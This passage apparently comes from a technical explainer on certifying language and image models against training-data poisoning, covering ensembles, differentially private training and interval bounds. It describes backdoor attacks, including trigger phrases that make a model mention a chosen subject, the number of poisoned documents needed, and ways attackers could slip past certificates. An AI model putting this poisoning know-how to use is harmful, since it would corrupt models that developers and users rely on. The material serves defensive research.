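The last row is higher because one attack has to work on many prompts at once. Stability guarantees cover very little text. For OLMo-1B, the basic vote certified an average of 6.1 tokens with one change and only half a token with nine. The corresponding averages for validity, without grouping prompts, were 20.8 and 9.2 tokens.

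In a separate test, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10 percent of the preference data, far more than any certificate covers. The poisoned examples trained the models to mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, when a prompt ended with a trigger phrase. For OLMo-1B, the attack raised the rate of such mentions by 48.9 percentage points in a single model and 5.7 points in the ensemble.

The validity guarantee covers only phrases the developer has listed, so an attacker could still make the model give the same harmful advice in other words. It also covers only the fine-tuning data. All the copies start from the same pretrained model, so one poisoned pretraining document could affect every vote.

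### Splitting a pretraining run

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 inserted documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. To certify a model against that many, a developer would need to divide the training data into at least 500 parts, even if the models trained on them always agreed. If the models' votes split 72 to 28, as in the cat example, the developer would need about 1,140 parts.

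Dividing the 260 billion tokens behind Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model into 500 parts leaves 520 million tokens for each. At the same ratio of data to parameters, that is enough to train a 26-million-parameter model. Training all 500 would take about 1/500 of the original compute, but the models would be far less capable, and voting would be unlikely to make up the difference. Keeping all 500 at the original size and quality would require 130 trillion tokens of separate data and 500 times the training compute. Generating each token of output would then require running all 500 full-size models.

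If the Lethal Dose Conjecture holds for language models, even a better defence would have most of this drawback. A skill that takes a tenth of the available data to learn could be protected against only about ten poisoned documents, up to a constant factor. Skills that take much less data to learn could have stronger protection.

Splitting the training data into fewer parts might stop known attacks without certifying much. With ten parts, 250 poisoned documents would put about 25 in each model's training data, and in Souly and colleagues' experiments even 100 were too few to plant the backdoor. But an attacker could submit ten times as many documents, and the certificate would cover at most five in total.

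The developer could also assign whole websites to parts, instead of single documents. An attacker who controls one site could then change only one vote, however many pages they poison. But the certificate would cover only a limited number of poisoned websites, so it would offer little protection against someone who can cheaply register hundreds of them.

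## Can clipping, noise or exhaustive computation cap a single model?

Yes, but the caps proved so far either hold for very few poisoned examples or apply only to small models. One method clips each example's contribution to every update and adds random noise. It works for networks of any size and limits the shift in every metric, but the noise makes the model less capable. The other method computes which models a poisoned training set could produce. Researchers have done this exactly only for linear models, and approximately for parts of small neural networks.

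### Clipping each gradient and adding noise

The stability bounds for gradient descent on deep networks assumed a limit on the gradient of every example an attacker might submit, and they allowed later steps to amplify a small early difference. *Differentially private SGD*, which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, deals with both weaknesses.

At each step, every training example joins the batch independently with the same small probability γ. The procedure computes each chosen example's gradient separately and shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, and updates the weights with the result.

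Clipping limits how far inserting one example can move the sum to at most C, whatever the example contains. With σ = 3, this is at most a third of the noise's standard deviation, so it is hard to tell from the noisy sum whether the example was in the batch.

Clipping alone would not be enough, because in the earlier example of a loss with two minima, even a tiny push across the peak between them sends training to the wrong one. Noise makes the weights random, so the poisoned example only changes how likely each set of weights is. Later steps on clean data may amplify the difference between two particular runs, but they can't make the distributions of weights with and without the poisoned example easier to tell apart.

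The developer must still account for every step at which the poisoned example might appear. When σ/γ is large, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) approximates each step as if the example always took part but the noise were 1/γ times as large. Over T steps, the example's effects add up to at most T times a single effect, while independent noise grows by a factor of √T. The total shift is therefore about √T × γ/σ standard deviations.

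In that paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, σ was 3, the average batch had 128 of the 50,000 images, and training ran for 3,125 steps, or eight passes through the data. By this formula, inserting or deleting one image shifts the result by 0.048 standard deviations.

The clipping works only if each gradient depends on a single example. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which breaks this condition by rescaling each image's features using averages over the whole batch. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the researchers froze these averages at their values from earlier training.

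### From privacy to a cap

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed *differential privacy* in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a dataset. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example and any collection B of possible models,

P(S produces a model in B) ≤ e^ε × P(S′ produces a model in B) + δ.

Start with δ = 0, and write p and p′ for the two probabilities. The definition gives p ≤ e^ε p′. It also applies to the models outside B, with the two training sets swapped, which gives 1 − p′ ≤ e^ε (1 − p). Adding the two inequalities gives

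1 + (p − p′) ≤ e^ε (1 − (p − p′)),

and therefore

p − p′ ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

The same limit applies to the average, over training runs, of a metric between 0 and 1. That average equals the probability that the metric exceeds a threshold u, averaged over all u between 0 and 1. None of these probabilities can move by more than the limit, so their average can't either. The cap c is therefore at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is about ε/2 when ε is small. A positive δ raises this bound by at most δ.

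For k replacements, we can again swap in the poisoned examples one at a time. Each swap multiplies a probability by at most e^ε, so k swaps multiply it by at most e^(kε), and we can replace ε with kε in the formula. This gives a tighter bound than adding up the caps for each swap. With ε = 0.01 and k = 250, the caps add up to 1.25, which rules nothing out because a probability can't change by more than 1, while the formula gives 0.85.

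| ε for one example | Poisoned examples | The average metric moves by at most | A one-in-a-million behaviour becomes at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 | 1.01 in a million |
| 0.01 | 250 | 0.85 | 12 in a million |
| 2 | 1 | 0.76 | 7.4 in a million |
| 2 | 6 | 0.99999 | 16 percent |

The last column uses the factor e^(kε) directly, which is often the more useful guarantee. A limit of 0.85 on the change in a metric rules out little, but if a clean model leaks a password once in a million attempts, 250 poisoned examples can raise that rate to at most 12 in a million on average.

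This guarantee for rare behaviour depends on δ being extremely small. Each swap multiplies the earlier δ terms by e^ε and adds another δ, so after k swaps the total is

δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

With ε = 0.01 and k = 250, this is about 1,100 times δ. If δ is one in a million, the limit on the password leak rises from 12 in a million to about 1,125 in a million, but if δ is 10⁻¹⁰, the limit hardly changes.

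Differential privacy also covers accuracy and refusal rates, which caused trouble for the stability bounds, because it limits how much poisoning can change the probability that the trained model falls in any given set. If that set contains the models the developer considers unacceptable, the cap limits how much poisoning can raise the probability of deploying one of them.

However, the attacker must not be able to predict the noise. Once the seed is fixed, training is deterministic and the definition guarantees nothing about a single run.

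McDiarmid's inequality needs a much smaller ε to give a narrow range. For a million examples and ε = 0.01, the cap of 0.005 gives a 95 percent range of ±6.8. Narrowing it to ±0.1 would require an ε of about 0.00015.

### Attacks on private training

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) gave an early version of this argument in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*. In their setup, the attacker tries to minimise a score, such as the distance between the trained model and a model the attacker wants. If the score is never negative and δ is 0, poisoning k examples can't reduce its expected value below e^(−kε) times its value without poisoning. So the attacker must change at least ln(τ)/ε examples to divide the expected score by τ. With ε = 0.01, halving it takes at least 70 examples, and dividing it by ten takes at least 231.

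This result holds even if the cost has no upper limit. When δ is positive, the proof needs an upper limit, because changing the probability of a model with an extremely high cost by δ could greatly change the average cost.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu analyze an attacker who knows the training set, the procedure and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise itself. They also built an attack that uses gradient descent to search for damaging training examples, and tried it on two older ways of training privately. One adds noise to the objective before training, and the other trains normally and adds noise to the finished model. The attack succeeded against both when it could change enough examples, but it did less damage than the theorem allows. They took this as a sign that differential privacy may protect better than the theory predicts, although a stronger attack might come closer to the theorem's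 limit.

### Certificates for triggered inputs

A developer can turn the cap into a certificate for an individual prediction. Suppose 90 percent of private training runs produce a model that labels a certain picture "cat". In a normal distribution, 90 percent of outcomes fall below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. With the CIFAR-10 settings, each inserted or deleted image shifts the outcome by at most about 0.048 standard deviations, so most runs would still label the picture "cat" after 26 insertions or deletions, or 13 replacements.

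This calculation uses the *privacy profile*, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. A single pair of values can greatly understate the protection. For example, the same training procedure satisfies the definition for one insertion or deletion with ε = 0.16 and δ = 0.00001. With only this pair, we can certify ten changes, since the 10 percent of runs that give another answer could grow to 10 × e^1.6, or 49.5 percent. Other pairs do better, and *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* combines all of them numerically.

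The paper also corrects certificates that Liu and colleagues published in 2023. Their proof assumed that a group of r examples could move the sum of clipped gradients no further than one example can, but the group can move it r times as far.

To use such a certificate, the developer has to estimate how often private training produces each answer, which requires many training runs. Even if 100 models all label a picture "cat", the developer can be 99.9 percent confident only that the true proportion is above 93 percent. The certificate then covers 31 insertions or deletions. The models can be trained in parallel, and the same models can be reused for every picture.

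Like the ensemble certificates, this one covers inputs that contain a trigger, unless the trigger alone would fool a cleanly trained model. The 2026 paper adds Gaussian noise to the test image as well as to the gradients. This gives a stronger guarantee, that the system labels the altered image the same way a cleanly trained system labels the original.

Under the Gaussian approximation, the square of the total shift is the sum of the squares of the shifts from the inserted images and the trigger. Suppose 90 percent of runs still output "cat" when the image is noisy, which allows a total shift of 1.28 standard deviations. Twenty inserted images account for 0.95, leaving about 0.86 for the trigger. If the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.2, as in one of the paper's MNIST experiments, the trigger can have a length of at most 0.17. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning a single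 pixel from black to white has a length of 1. The certificate therefore covers only very faint triggers, unless the developer adds enough noise to obscure the picture.

All these experiments used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet. Training used 50 altered copies of each image to recover some of the accuracy lost to noise. The certificates cover only the MNIST or CIFAR-10 examples, not the ImageNet data.

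McDiarmid's inequality is uninformative here too. Replacing one CIFAR-10 image can move a metric by up to 0.038, which gives a 95 percent range of ±11.6. More training data would not narrow this range if the batch size, noise and number of passes stayed the same. The limit on one image's effect would fall in proportion to 1/√n, but the range is proportional to that limit times √n.

### Privately trained language models

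In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model that it had trained from scratch with differential privacy (ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰). Google compared its abilities to those of models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier, so the private training made it much less capable.

The table above gives a cap of 0.76 for ε = 2, which is probably higher than necessary. If the whole run has a privacy profile close to that of Gaussian noise, the same ε and δ correspond to a shift of 0.33 standard deviations and a cap of about 0.13. Under the same assumption, ten poisoned examples could still move a metric by up to 0.90.

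In this guarantee, one example is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is shorter than many documents. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, so they would fill at least 410 sequences. VaultGemma's guarantee rules out almost nothing for an attack of that size, even by the more favourable calculation. The attack might still fail, because clipping and noise also make it harder for the model to learn from a few hundred documents, but such a failure would not lower the proven cap.

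To protect whole documents or websites, a developer would have to treat each one as a single example and clip its total contribution. The model would then learn less from long documents, and the noise would have to hide a larger unit of data.

### Tracking every weight an attacker could produce

A differential privacy guarantee has to hold for every possible training set. A developer might get a tighter bound by considering only training sets close to their own. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) does this by computing limits on every weight as training proceeds.

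The initial weights are known, so each weight's interval starts as a single point. For each batch, the method calculates how far each example's gradient could vary, given the current weight intervals. It then calculates the largest and smallest average gradient the attacker could cause and uses them to update the intervals.

To cover arbitrary poisoned examples, training has to clip every coordinate of each gradient to between −κ and κ. Suppose a batch has 1,000 examples, each with a gradient of 0.1 for a certain weight, and κ is 1. An attacker who replaces ten of them can move the average from 0.1 to anything between 0.089 and 0.109. With a step size of 1, the interval for this weight is then 0.02 wide.

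At the next step, the gradients of the clean examples are uncertain too, because they depend on weights that now lie in intervals. When training ends, the method checks whether any weights within the final intervals would change a prediction. If none would, the attack cannot change that prediction.

The result holds for one model with a fixed seed, so it needs no secret noise and works against an attacker who knows the seed. Like the ensemble certificates, it applies when the developer has only the poisoned data. But it doesn't provide the cap that McDiarmid's inequality requires, because another training set might produce much wider intervals.

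### Why the intervals become too wide

Interval arithmetic treats related quantities as if they varied independently. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and loss w²/2, so the gradient is w. With a step size of 0.1, every update multiplies the weight by 0.9, so any two runs move closer together. If we know only that w lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic combines the lowest weight, −1, with the highest gradient, 1, and gives a new lower limit of −1.1. That weight and gradient can't occur together. After 50 steps, the calculated interval is ±117, while the true one is ±0.005.

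The method also allows the attacker to choose different poisoned examples for every weight, although the same examples must affect all of them, and to put n poisoned examples in each batch, even if the whole dataset contains only n. The guarantees still hold under both simplifications, but the intervals become even wider. Sosnin and colleagues therefore found that useful guarantees often required large batches or few passes through the data.

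The test of this widening used 128 points in two interlocking half-moon shapes. The classifier had ten weights and was trained for 14 updates, and the attacker could flip one label. The table shows the total width of the intervals and the time needed to compute them. The exact methods solve an optimisation problem that accounts for how the weights depend on one another.

| Method | Total width of the intervals | Time |
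|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Linear approximation of all 14 updates together | 207.7 | 2.6 minutes |
| Exact, but one update at a time | 198.5 | 4.8 minutes |
| Exact, all 14 updates together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Computing each update exactly helps little if the method reduces the result to a separate interval for each weight before the next update. Most of the improvement comes from following the whole training run at once. For every weight, some label flip reached each end of the exact interval, so no method could make those intervals narrower.

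### Results for neural networks

The larger experiments all used interval arithmetic, and training usually took less than twice as long as a result. For a network with 50 hidden neurons trained on about 2 million household electricity records, the limit on prediction error remained useful even when the attacker could slightly alter every record.

For MNIST, Sosnin and colleagues considered only flipped labels. They reduced each image to 32 features and trained a linear classifier with three updates, each using all 60,000 images. An ensemble of 3,000 separately trained models gave stronger certificates than the intervals at every budget they tested, but it took about 20 hours, while the intervals took a few seconds.

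A test on retinal scans was closer to how developers fine-tune models. The researchers first trained a small convolutional network to separate normal scans from abnormal ones, leaving out one type of abnormality. They then retrained its final layers on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed the missing type. If the attacker could change only labels, the certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch were wrong, equal to a fifth of the number of scans showing the missing type. The guarantees weakened faster when the attacker could also change the images.

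The results for backdoors were poor. Certified accuracy fell below 50 percent when the attacker could change each pixel of a test scan by 0.009, even with no poisoned training data. As with the private certificates, a guarantee about poisoning could cover the trigger only if the defender first made the model resistant to altered inputs.

The largest network in these experiments was PilotNet, which predicts steering angles from a car's camera. The researchers again exposed only the final layers to poisoning. They retrained these layers on a video with difficult lighting, let the attacker alter some of the recorded steering angles, and calculated a limit on the resulting error. The limit rose quickly as they allowed larger alterations. These layers are tiny compared with a language model, and retraining them took far fewer updates than training a language model from scratch.

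Intervals can also reduce the noise needed for private predictions. For a yes-or-no classifier, the simplest method adds enough noise to hide a complete change of answer. If a prediction provably stays the same after n replacements, Sosnin and colleagues multiply the noise by e^(−εn/6), which is about 0.007 for ε = 2 and n = 15. In three experiments, including one on film reviews, this kept accuracy close to its noise-free level at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the simplest method needed. The guarantee covers each answer separately, so the loss of privacy adds up as users ask more questions.

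### Solving for the worst attack

In later work on exact certification, Sosnin and colleagues put the attack, the training run and the final test into one optimisation problem. Its variables include a yes-or-no value for whether the attacker changes each training example, and the weights after every update. Equations connect each set of weights to the next. The objective is the attacker's goal, such as maximising the number of test errors.

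Every solution the solver finds is a working attack, which gives a lower limit on the possible damage. The solver also computes an upper limit that no attack can exceed. When the two limits are equal, the developer knows the exact worst case for that training set, seed and budget. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

So far, this has worked only for a single linear layer. The datasets had 80, 100 and 320 training examples, and the solver had an hour on eight processor threads for each problem. For label flips among 100 half-moon points, it could prove that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker changed at most five labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six.

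How hard it is to find the worst attack depends on the loss function as well as the number of poisoned examples. On a linear regression problem about diabetes, the solver found the worst attack with 50 altered values out of 320. The attacker aimed to keep the training loss high, and the best attack made the loss oscillate instead of settling. Regression is easier for the solver because its loss has no thresholds. In the classification problems, each example adds a yes-or-no variable at every update to record whether it currently has a nonzero loss.

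Faster methods such as interval arithmetic certified an accuracy of 0 percent in all these experiments, because a few poisoned examples are a large share of such small datasets.

### Why exact answers are hard to compute

A better solver would extend these results, but probably no fast method works for every dataset. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied the smallest number of training labels an attacker must flip so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and gives a chosen test input the label the attacker wants. They proved that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is *NP-complete*. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and a fast algorithm for one such problem would give fast algorithms for all of them.

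The proof starts from a known NP-complete problem, finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. Each point becomes a training example with its own feature and a negative label. Each link becomes a positive example with the features of both its endpoints and one extra feature. The test input has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants the classifier to label it negative.

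Consider linear classifiers without a constant term. To make the test input negative, the extra feature must have a negative weight. A link's example can then stay positive only if at least one of its endpoints has a positive weight. But a positive weight makes that endpoint's own example positive, so the attacker must have flipped its label. The attacker could flip the link's label instead, but flipping one endpoint costs no more. The smallest successful attack therefore corresponds to the smallest set of points that touches every link. (The published proof sketch overlooks classifiers with a negative constant term, which can avoid these flips. Adding enough positive examples with all features set to zero rules them out.)

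This result concerns the hardest datasets, so many real ones may be easier. It also concerns whether any linear classifier fits the poisoned labels. A particular training procedure might not find that classifier, so an attack that looks possible by this measure could still fail against the developer's actual model.

For larger datasets, Gupta and colleagues calculate a lower limit on the number of labels an attacker must change by dividing the training examples into small groups. In each group, they find the fewest labels that any classifier giving the attacker's answer must contradict. The attacker needs one classifier for all the groups, so the sum of these numbers can't exceed the true minimum. A separate search for actual classifiers gives an upper limit. In a set of several thousand handwritten digits, this search found a picture of a 0 that a linear classifier could label as a 4 after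 the attacker relabelled two training images.
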